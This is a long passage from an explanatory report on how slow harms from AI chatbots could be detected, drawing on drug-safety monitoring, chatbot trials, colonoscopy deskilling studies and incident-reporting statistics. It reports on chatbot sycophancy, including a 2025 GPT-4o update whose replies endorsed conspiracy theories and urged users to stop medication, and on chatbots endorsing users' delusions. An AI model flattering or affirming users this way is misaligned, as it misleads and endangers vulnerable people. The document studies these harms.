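On these questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between warm and cold chatbots after four weeks. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimated difference was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary.) That is a precise result for a psychological trial, but it does not rule out harm to many people if the number of users is large enough. Suppose 10% of people score badly enough to need help. If everyone's score worsened by 0.05 standard deviations, the share would rise to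 about 10.9%, or 9,000 extra people in every million.

People who discussed personal matters with a chatbot ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The politics group had improved, while those who discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and one-month groups, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial, but it suggests that people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit more than they were harmed.

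*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the updated report, the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes.

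Both findings support only limited conclusions. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the null result shows only that one kind was about as good or bad as another. Likewise, a trial comparing Bex with Vincent's, the two Australian headache powders, would have found similar kidney damage in both groups. The researchers also did not assign people to heavier use. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely, just as Spühler and Zollinger's patients in Zurich may have taken headache pills because their kidneys were already failing.

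The clearest sign of harm in a randomised trial concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophancy made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict, even after one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Most had 12 conversations about personal decisions with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no chatbot.

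By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, felt just as well understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. They had chosen topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

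The comparison with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of flattery well, but it can't show how chatbots affect people who would otherwise not have used one. The group without a chatbot could have helped show this, but its members filled in surveys only at the start and the end.

Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with a non-chatbot control and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But their trial had only about 90 people in each group, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

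Studies have also found benefits. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people who used an AI companion for a week felt less lonely just after using it. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots lifted people's mood about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did right after a conversation, although this advantage shrank over the month.

Only one of these studies followed people for as long as a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. When the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later use, heavier initial use did not directly predict lower well-being at the second survey. They did find a small indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the second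 survey saw less of others in person and had lower well-being.

This fits the idea that chatbots replace human company, but it fits other explanations equally well. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so nobody can tell which changed first. Someone who lost a partner might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to Character.AI, all because of that loss. Almost two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out, and the survey can't show whether they were doing better or worse than those who stayed. Everyone was already a user at the first survey, so any harm from the first few months of use would already be included in the starting scores.

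### Doctors with the software switched off

Deskilling is easier to test, at least in principle, because an investigator can switch the system off and check whether people do worse than they did before they had it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

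Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied past colonoscopies by 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for detecting adenomas during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the figures. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In colonoscopies done without the software in the three months after it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the rate had not changed, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The research team told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

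The fall is unlikely to be chance alone, but it could have causes other than deskilling. The study had no group of doctors who never got the software, so a change in season or in the mix of patients could have produced the same drop. If doctors tended to use the software on patients at higher risk, the patients examined without it would also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but those capture only part of a patient's risk.

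They also told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the drop was larger in centres with higher starting rates. This is less surprising statistically, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one quarter has probably had some luck, and its rate tends to fall the next quarter whether or not anyone's skill has changed.

No doctor could have noticed a change of this size in their own work, because one who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients could easily find them in 20 or 36 of the next 100 with the same skill. As with rofecoxib, someone has to add up the records to detect the harm.

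A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before, during and after their use of AI software. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. Between the first and last phases, the rate fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

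Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, deskilling might be real but fade once doctors go back to working alone. That is limited reassurance, because hospitals usually keep the software they buy, and a doctor who uses it on most patients is normally in the same position as the Polish doctors.

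The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it would have done little to erode their skill. The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to, because a true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and the one for the experienced Norwegians was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

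Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a longer study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline over the three years after the software was introduced. Three years is a more useful period for detecting a slow harm, but doctors also gain experience in that time. Without a comparison group that never had the software, improvement from experience could hide a loss of skill.

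Any loss must be weighed against what the software adds. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths.

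The relative fall in Poland was about 21%. If both figures held everywhere, a clinic that used the software for half its patients would find about as many adenomas as it did before buying it, and a clinic that used it for everyone would find more. The trials may also overstate the software's benefit, because they compare examinations with it to examinations without it, and doctors may already have become worse at examining without it.

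### Learning a skill in the first place

A student who learns with AI may never acquire an ability that others gain through practice. This isn't quite deskilling, because the student had no earlier ability to lose, so a before-and-after comparison can't detect it. The student is harmed if they do worse on an unaided test than they would have done had they learned without AI. That difference can only be estimated from a group of similar students who learned without it.

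The Norwegian trial also tested learning, though it had no such group. Seven of its 13 doctors were relative beginners who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. With the software, they found polyps in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of the gain to last after the software was taken away. The rate stayed higher, at 36.3%, but by then the patients were older and more of them had symptoms. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.03, practically no change.

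The software helped beginners while it was on, but they learned nothing measurable from it. It is unclear whether it also held them back. The last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and the beginners might have been expected to improve with that much practice anyway. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge.

### Weeks of study, years of use

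Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, reviewed how researchers study the effects of chatbots over time. The controlled studies they describe lasted three to 12 weeks. Longer ones are difficult because participants drop out, and those who remain know that somebody is reading their conversations. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods and more natural behaviour, but they can't establish cause on their own, and companies hold most of them. Simulating users is cheap and harms nobody, but simulations become less realistic the longer they run, and they can't reveal a harm that is missing from the data they are based on.

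A four-week trial at 12 powders a day, the most that the Newcastle kidney patients usually took, would have given each volunteer 141 grams of phenacetin. The patients had taken 2 kilograms or more. The trial would very likely have shown headache relief and no kidney damage. The chatbot trials also involve little exposure. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to their chatbot for less than three and a half hours in total over the month. Someone who uses a companion app for an hour every evening passes that total in four days.

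Short trials are still useful. Rofecoxib probably raised the risk of heart attacks within weeks or months, and a short trial with enough patients could have detected this. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice also appeared early and then persisted, but the researchers could not tell whether it would grow, level off or disappear over a year of use.

In a longer trial, the model would also go out of date. Even Ibrahim and colleagues, who collected their data between January and April 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Researchers can still study flattery in successive models because it is a general feature.

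Hardly anyone looks for slow psychological harm after an AI system is released. In *Alignment Plausibility*, a proposal for regulating AI in health care, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) write that systematic monitoring of psychological outcomes beyond acute crises "remains rare". Developers concentrate on suicide and self-harm, which are visible and expose them to lawsuits. A system that scans for dangerous messages will not flag someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends.

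### Which harms would anyone notice?

The black kidney tips found in Melbourne were distinctive and rare elsewhere, while heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib looked like other heart attacks, which are common. The suspected harms of AI range between these two cases. The table lists them starting with those easiest to recognise in a single person.

| Suspected harm | Would one case stand out? | How common is it without AI? | What could find it |
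|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion built up with a chatbot | Often, if someone reads the transcript | Uncommon | Reports from clinicians and families |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Sometimes, but the line between habit and disorder is unclear | Impossible, though people come to depend on other things | Reports, and surveys with an agreed definition |
| Loss of an expert's unaided skill | No, because results vary from month to month | Fairly common, through age or lack of practice | Regular tests with the system off, and a comparison group |
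| Failure to learn a skill | No | Very common | Randomised trials that end in an unaided test |
| Loneliness, depression, less satisfying friendships | No | Very common | Large comparisons over years |

No trial has measured how often chatbots cause delusions, and none is likely to, since it would mean deliberately encouraging someone's delusion. Researchers can still test the model's side of the conversation. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in which a long conversation history was enough to make a model give delusional replies. But a transcript may show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion without showing whether the delusion would have developed anyway.

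Emotional dependence on a chatbot has a background rate of zero, because nobody can depend on a chatbot without using one. Comparing its rate in users and non-users will therefore always make chatbots look harmful. It would be fairer to compare how often chatbot users and similar non-users depend on anything, including a chatbot, a game or a drug, to the point that their lives suffer.

The harms lowest in the table could affect the most people. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. If depression rose by one percentage point among daily users, no doctor would notice, and most of the trials so far would have missed it too.

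## Collecting reports of suspected harm

Governments began collecting reports of suspected drug reactions because of thalidomide, not phenacetin. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1956 and in Britain in 1958, and its manufacturer promoted it for morning sickness. The first reports of babies with malformed limbs came from Germany in 1959, but the manufacturer denied that the drug was to blame. In 1961 an Australian doctor described similar cases in a short letter to the *Lancet*, and by early December the drug was off the market in Germany and Britain. An estimated 10,000 babies worldwide had malformations linked to it, more than 500 of them in Britain, according to the official *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*.

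When the MP Kenneth Robinson told Parliament in 1963 that the public was "almost uniquely unprotected", Britain had no formal system for monitoring the safety of medicines. That June, ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop, and on 4 May 1964 he wrote to every doctor in the country. He asked them to report promptly "any untoward condition in a patient" that might be due to a drug, even if they had no proof. He promised that nobody would use the reports to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions. The reply cards were yellow, so the scheme became known as the Yellow Card. Up to 100 cards a week arrived in the first year.

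By then, Kincaid-Smith and her colleagues had already presented their evidence in Prague about painkillers and kidneys, so the scheme came too late to reveal phenacetin's harm.

A small country may have too few users of a drug to detect a rare reaction. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore started an international programme with 10 countries in 1968. National centres assess their own reports, remove anything that identifies the patient and send them to VigiBase, a shared database in Sweden. VigiBase held more than 17 million reports by May 2018, according to Medsafe (2018), New Zealand's medicines regulator. The programme had 178 member countries by November 2023, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre.

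In the United States, the FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, on products from vaccines to pet food. On 11 March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The system began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. The public can now see reports as they come in instead of every three months. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the launch did not change what companies have to submit. Faster publication helps with sudden harms, but it makes little difference when years pass before anyone reports the harm.

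### From the doctor to the assessor

A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product, and an adverse event or other observation, such as misuse. These are the minimum criteria in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. The reporter can be a relative or friend of the patient. The guideline also lets companies treat the development of dependency as a serious event, even if the patient isn't hospitalised. But the minimum criteria don't include dose or length of use, so a report of kidney failure can be valid without saying whether the patient took the drug for a week or for 15 years.

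Suppose a British doctor suspects that a painkiller has damaged a patient's kidneys. She fills in a form on the Yellow Card website, using a reference number from her own records in place of the patient's name, and receives an automatic email confirming receipt. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme, and its guide *Pharmacovigilance* describes the next steps. The form loads into a database, and staff check that it has the required details and is accurate. Software then looks for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected.

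If this painkiller and kidney damage are such a pair, a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists examines the reports alongside trials, published cases, company data and foreign databases. The team may ask the doctor for more information. An expert committee advises the MHRA, which can add a warning, restrict the drug's use or, rarely, take it off the market. The doctor will not hear what the team concluded about her patient, because the agency assesses reports together and does not assign an outcome to each one.

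### Six reports for every hundred reactions

Most drug reactions never reach a scheme like this. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which investigators searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many were missing from the official reports. The median share missing was 94%. For more serious reactions, the median was 80% in the general practice studies that looked at them separately and 95% in the hospital studies that did so.

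Analysts can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor, because the share of cases that go unreported varies too much. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%. One hundred reports would represent about 560 cases at 82% and 5,000 at 98%.

A systematic review in 2009 found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated that review. The British review rejected making reporting a legal duty because this had not raised reporting rates in other countries. Regional centres that gave doctors feedback did better, as did a scheme for HIV drugs whose forms left out anything that could identify the patient. The HIV scheme brought in 207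 reports in its first seven months, compared with 112 in the seven months before.

The number of reports also depends on publicity. Reports to the Yellow Card scheme rose in the mid-1970s after the withdrawal of practolol, a heart drug that damaged the eyes and skin, and again in 2000 during a national vaccination campaign against meningitis C. A sudden rise may therefore mean that a product has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that it has been in the news. Some reports are duplicates, for example when a patient and the manufacturer report the same case.

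Even a complete and accurate set of reports would not show how common a harm is, because it would leave out people who used the product without trouble. Fifty reports of kidney failure would be alarming for a drug with 10,000 users, but could easily be coincidences for a drug with 50 million. The FDA warns that its reports can't be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

### Why slow harm is reported least

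A report begins when somebody suspects that a drug caused a harm. With thalidomide, the link was relatively easy to suspect because the malformations were rare and visible at birth, and a doctor could ask the mother what she had taken a few months earlier. When a patient's kidneys failed after ten years of taking headache powders, neither the patient nor the doctor had much reason to blame the powders, which had seemed harmless until then.

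The median under-reporting rate of 94% is probably too low for slow harms, because the investigators could count only reactions that they recognised as reactions. About 100 people a year came to the Royal Newcastle Hospital with kidney disease from painkillers. If doctors had recognised the cause every time and reported 6% of cases, they would have sent six reports a year. If they had recognised it in one case in ten and reported 6% of those, they would have sent roughly one report every 20 months.

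Reporting schemes also focus mainly on new products. Since 1976, new medicines in Britain have carried a black triangle, and the Yellow Card scheme has asked doctors to report every suspected reaction to them. For older medicines, it has asked only for serious reactions. This is a sensible use of doctors' time, since less is known about new drugs, but slow harm may not appear until a product is old. Phenacetin had been on sale for 77 years when the scheme started. Kidney failure would have counted as a serious reaction, but a doctor would have reported it only if they suspected that phenacetin powders had caused it.

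The people who took the powders could not have reported the harm themselves either, because the Yellow Card scheme did not accept reports directly from patients for its first four decades. An official working party reaffirmed that policy in the 1980s, and the later review recommended ending it.

Reports can still reveal damage to internal organs. According to the review, the scheme helped identify kidney failure caused by *Aristolochia*, a plant in some Chinese herbal remedies, which Britain then banned. But many of its other successes involved more conspicuous events, such as seizures, torn tendons and sudden cardiac deaths. Publicity can also help with slow harm, because a news story may prompt people to connect an old habit with a present illness. The resulting burst of reports is hard to interpret, but without the publicity people might not report the harm at all.

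### News stories and viral posts

MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* includes software, apps and AI among the medical devices the scheme already covers. A radiologist can therefore report a faulty system for reading scans, but a general-purpose chatbot is not usually sold as a medical device, so the scheme may not cover it.

The best-known collections of AI harms consist mostly of news. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but its entries are typically news events involving an AI system. One entry concerned New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI monitor that gathers incidents from headlines around the world. These collections are useful for tracking misuse and public scandals,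 but less useful for tracking slow harm, which rarely makes the news.

Users can also complain on social media, and this worked well in April 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, people soon began posting examples of sycophantic replies, including some that endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Some tested the chatbot with deliberately absurd prompts and shared the results. OpenAI had restored the earlier version by 29 April, about a week after the update.

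Dai and colleagues argue that Twitter worked as a crude system for adding up reports, because likes and reposts showed OpenAI that many people had the same problem. But the fault was unusually easy to spot this way. It appeared suddenly and affected all sorts of users, and anyone could demonstrate it with a single, often funny, screenshot. OpenAI could also fix it simply by going back to the previous version.

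Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. Dai and colleagues think they resulted from longer patterns of conversation. The stories reached national magazines and newspapers but did not lead to a similarly quick and public fix. One reason is that the problem was harder to solve. Dai and colleagues suspect another is that the stories came across as individual tragedies rather than as evidence of a fault in the system.

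Forum posts can reveal slow changes even when nobody is complaining. Dai and colleagues found that posts on r/ChatGPT about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An analyst could have seen this growth almost as it happened, and it would have been a good reason to start looking for emotional dependence. But the posts could not show how many people were affected or whether they were worse off.

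### The accounts collected by the Human Line Project

The closest thing to drug-reaction reports for chatbots comes from a support group, the Human Line Project in Montreal, which put a form on its website for people who believed that a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or someone else's. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses from August 2025 to February 2026. After they removed duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, 185 of the 237 responses remained. Of these, 95 were about the writer and 90 were about someone else, usually a close relative or partner.

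Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). In 47 of those 102, the person believed that the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 57% described isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship, 21% a hospital admission and 17% the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

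It was difficult to tell from a short written account whether someone was deluded. Before the third rater stepped in, the pairs agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

First-hand and second-hand accounts differed sharply on some points and hardly at all on others.

| What the account described | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
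|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight into the illness | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 19% | 48% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations. People may not recognise their own delusions and so leave them out of their accounts, or relatives may report mainly the worst cases. The similar rates of hospital admission suggest that severity is not the whole explanation. The wording of the form may also have affected the reports, since it asked relatives directly about isolation and whether the person had called the AI conscious. Relatives would notice if someone withdrew from them, but few would have read the conversations, which may be why they rarely mentioned that the chatbot had encouraged harm.

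A reporting scheme for chatbots would need accounts from both users and other people, since only someone else can report a user's suicide. Phenacetin also required both kinds of account, because so many heavy users denied taking it.

The accounts can't show that chatbots caused the delusions. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported a psychiatric diagnosis. The figure for the whole sample is 32%, but the form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Some people may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill. Morrin and colleagues had no comparison group and no way to check the diagnoses. They also could not ask people follow-up questions, as the MHRA can, because the Human Line Project had removed all contact details. They call their findings "preliminary signal detection", not evidence of cause or of how common the problem is. ChatGPT alone has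 about 900 million weekly users, so 185 accounts could be most cases of a very rare harm or a tiny fraction of a common one.

Two of the researchers have had funding from OpenAI for other mental health research, and another runs the Human Line Project.

In most of the 86 accounts that included a date, the harm reportedly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged the sycophantic update in April, the same month ChatGPT began remembering earlier conversations. They add that the cluster may simply reflect growing use. The update lasted only about a week, so it can't alone explain cases that started in the summer. Press coverage in May and June may also have led people to blame a chatbot for problems that began around then.

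The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, and the middle half of the figures ran from 5 to 24 months. Morrin and colleagues take this as a hint that the risk may emerge over sustained use. It is weak evidence for a slow-onset harm, because only 64 accounts gave a figure, and length of use doesn't show how long symptoms took to appear. Someone who had used ChatGPT for a year might have become deluded in the first month or the last. It is also unclear whether 12 months is unusual, since many people without problems had been using chatbots for a year by then. The median length of symptoms was four months, but subtracting it from 12 would not give the time to onset, because most of the symptom figures came from relatives and nearly all of the use figures came from the users themselves.

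### Two designs for a reporting scheme

A permanent scheme could ask everyone when they first used the system, how much they used it and when the trouble began. Dai and colleagues propose a general design for such schemes, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report an experience that seems harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when the reports show a worrying pattern. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no such scheme for AI is in mainstream use.

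Dai and colleagues stress combining reports to find patterns because many complaint systems don't do it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond, but they know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to enforcement or new laws. By contrast, analysts of US vaccine reports look for unusually frequent reactions. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the reports helped establish that the extra risk was mainly in younger men.

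The design could suit slow harm better than a form about a single bad answer. Dai and colleagues suggest that reports could cover a longer series of conversations, such as two weeks of a model telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one". Relatives could also submit reports, and many mild complaints could add up to a warning.

How well a reporting scheme works depends largely on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix a fault quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A charity or government agency can put pressure on the developer, but it has little information beyond the reports, and charities often run out of money. A hospital that buys an AI system falls between the two. Dai and some of her colleagues studied clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments, and found types of error that could endanger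 patients. Any open scheme could also receive organised false complaints, or too few reports because people don't know it exists.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), want the government to run a reporting system for AI incidents. They examined 11 American reporting systems, covering medicines, transport and digital security, along with 21 studies of how well such systems work. Under their plan, AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and businesses could report anything else voluntarily. A central office would send each report to the agency with the relevant expertise and publish anonymised data for researchers.

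Developers may hesitate to report their own failures if doing so could lead to lawsuits or fines. Gailmard and colleagues therefore propose protecting companies that report promptly and openly, unless the companies were wilfully negligent. Dunlop's promise to British doctors in 1964 served the same purpose. Gailmard and colleagues also propose reviewing the list regularly and adding to it as new risks become clear.

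The short list is meant to keep trivial reports from overwhelming agencies, but it would exclude most slow harm at first. Emotional dependence and deskilling would reach the system only through voluntary reports, which people often fail to make. Dai and colleagues' design would collect more of these reports, but also more noise. The two designs could work together, and a developer's duty to report might eventually extend to patterns in its users' complaints.

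Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to interpret without figures on how many people use a model and for what, and that people can report only what they recognise. The family of someone with a delusion may well recognise that something is wrong, but the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study could not have reported their falling detection rate, because none of them could have noticed it.

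## Finding a signal in the reports by statistics

Reports can't show how common a harm is, but an analyst can check them for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. The analyst doesn't need to know how many people used the product to do this.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 21,000 reports. Of these, 1,000 are about product X, and 30 of those mention a particular harm. The other 20,000 are about other products, and 200 of them mention the same harm.

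| | Reports naming the harm | Reports naming something else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the harm's share of reports on product X by its share of reports on all other products. The harm makes up 30 of the 1,000 reports on product X (3%) and 200 of the 20,000 reports on other products (1%), so the ratio is 3.0. The reporting odds ratio divides the odds instead, 30/970 by 200/19,800, which gives 3.06. The arithmetic is the same as for a relative risk and an odds ratio, but the totals are reports, not people, so a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that users of product X have three times the risk.

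*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets the minimum for a signal at three cases, a proportional reporting ratio of 2, and a chi-squared value of 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from what chance alone would produce. Product X passes easily, with a value of about 33. A product with 3 such reports out of 100 would have the same ratio of 3.0 but would fail because its chi-squared value would be only about 2.2.

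Evans and colleagues applied these conditions to Yellow Card reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, which suggests that the method picks up real harms. Another 13% probably came from the illness that the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. A chatbot database would also contain signals that came from users' existing illnesses, because people who are already depressed may be more likely to seek out a companion app.

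Very small counts can produce large ratios. If an analyst expects 0.05 reports of a reaction and one arrives, the observed count is 20 times the expected one, but a single report is weak evidence. Bayesian methods start from the assumption that nothing unusual is happening and move away from it only as reports accumulate, which is called shrinkage. One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts. One report against an expected 0.05 then gives a ratio of 2.7 instead of 20, while 100 reports against an expected 5 still give about 18.

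In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) say that these methods can reveal harms early, including late-onset reactions. They warn that many published studies treat the ratios as if they measured risk. Specialists must read the individual reports before calling a high ratio a signal in the full sense.

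The ratio can change even when the harm doesn't. Suppose the maker of product X changes the product's tone of voice, and 2,000 annoyed users send in reports. The 30 reports of harm are now 1% of 3,000, and the ratio falls to 1. Chatbot users complain about many things, so an open reporting scheme could easily hide a signal this way.

Under-reporting does less damage when it is even. If people report only 6% of all harms, whatever the product, every count in the table shrinks by the same factor and the ratios stay the same, although the counts may become too small to test. But slow harms are rarely under-reported so evenly. If doctors who shared Spühler and Zollinger's suspicion of sulfonamides had been filing reports, a statistician might well have found a signal for those drugs.

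Doctors who did suspect the headache powders would have named aspirin, phenacetin and caffeine together, making all three seem harmful. Estacio-Moreno, Toussaint and Bousquet (2008), in *Mining for Adverse Drug Events with Formal Concept Analysis*, describe a similar mistake in French data, where an earlier analysis had linked opium to diarrhoea. The patients had taken a product that combined colchicine, which causes diarrhoea, with opium to reduce it. Estacio-Moreno and colleagues avoid such errors by grouping drugs that patients took together. Reports about someone who uses two chatbots and a social media app could create the same confusion.

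### When every product causes the harm

Disproportionality analysis can miss a harm entirely when similar products all cause it. Suppose a database covers ten chatbots and nothing else. Each has 2,000 reports, of which 60, or 3%, describe emotional dependence. An analyst who compares any one chatbot's share with the share for the other nine gets a ratio of 1, which is no signal. If the share rose to 15% for all ten, the ratio would still be 1.

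This could easily happen, because developers build chatbots in similar ways. Many train their models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them, so several companies could independently end up with sycophantic models. Developers also copy one another's features, such as memory across sessions.

Drug databases largely avoid this problem because they cover so many unrelated products. Pacaci, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *Immune checkpoint inhibitors and myocarditis–myositis–myasthenia gravis overlap*, studied a family of cancer drugs that can cause inflammation of the heart, inflammation of the muscles and the disorder myasthenia gravis in the same patient. Only 151 of 15.2 million reports to the FDA named all three conditions, and 131 of those involved one of these drugs. The reporting odds ratio against all other medicines was 397. Comparing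 the two main types of these drugs only with each other would have given a ratio of about 1.7.

A database of AI harms would therefore need reports on other products, and the choice of products would affect the results. Compared with spreadsheets, almost any product people can talk to would produce a signal for emotional dependence. Video games and social media would be a stricter comparison, because people also complain about using them compulsively. But the more harm those products do, the safer chatbots would look by comparison.

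One very popular product can cause a similar problem. In this invented database, product A supplies 90% of the reports.

| Product | All reports | Reports of dependence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| B | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| All others | 500 | 5 | 1% |

B has a ratio of 1.04 compared with everything else in the database, because nearly all the other reports are about A. The ratio for A is 1.5, so neither reaches 2. Statisticians say that A is masking B, because if the analyst leaves A out, the ratio for B rises to 3.0 and B just passes all three of Evans and colleagues' conditions.

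Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, looked for masking in almost 50,000 combinations of drug and reaction from the European Union's drug-reaction database and the drug company Pfizer's. Removing the products that masked the most revealed 974 more disproportionate combinations in the European database, including some genuine reactions. But they concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects reactions that people seldom report.

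That is less reassuring for AI, because a large drug database covers thousands of products, whereas ChatGPT is so popular that most of the reports in a chatbot database could be about it.

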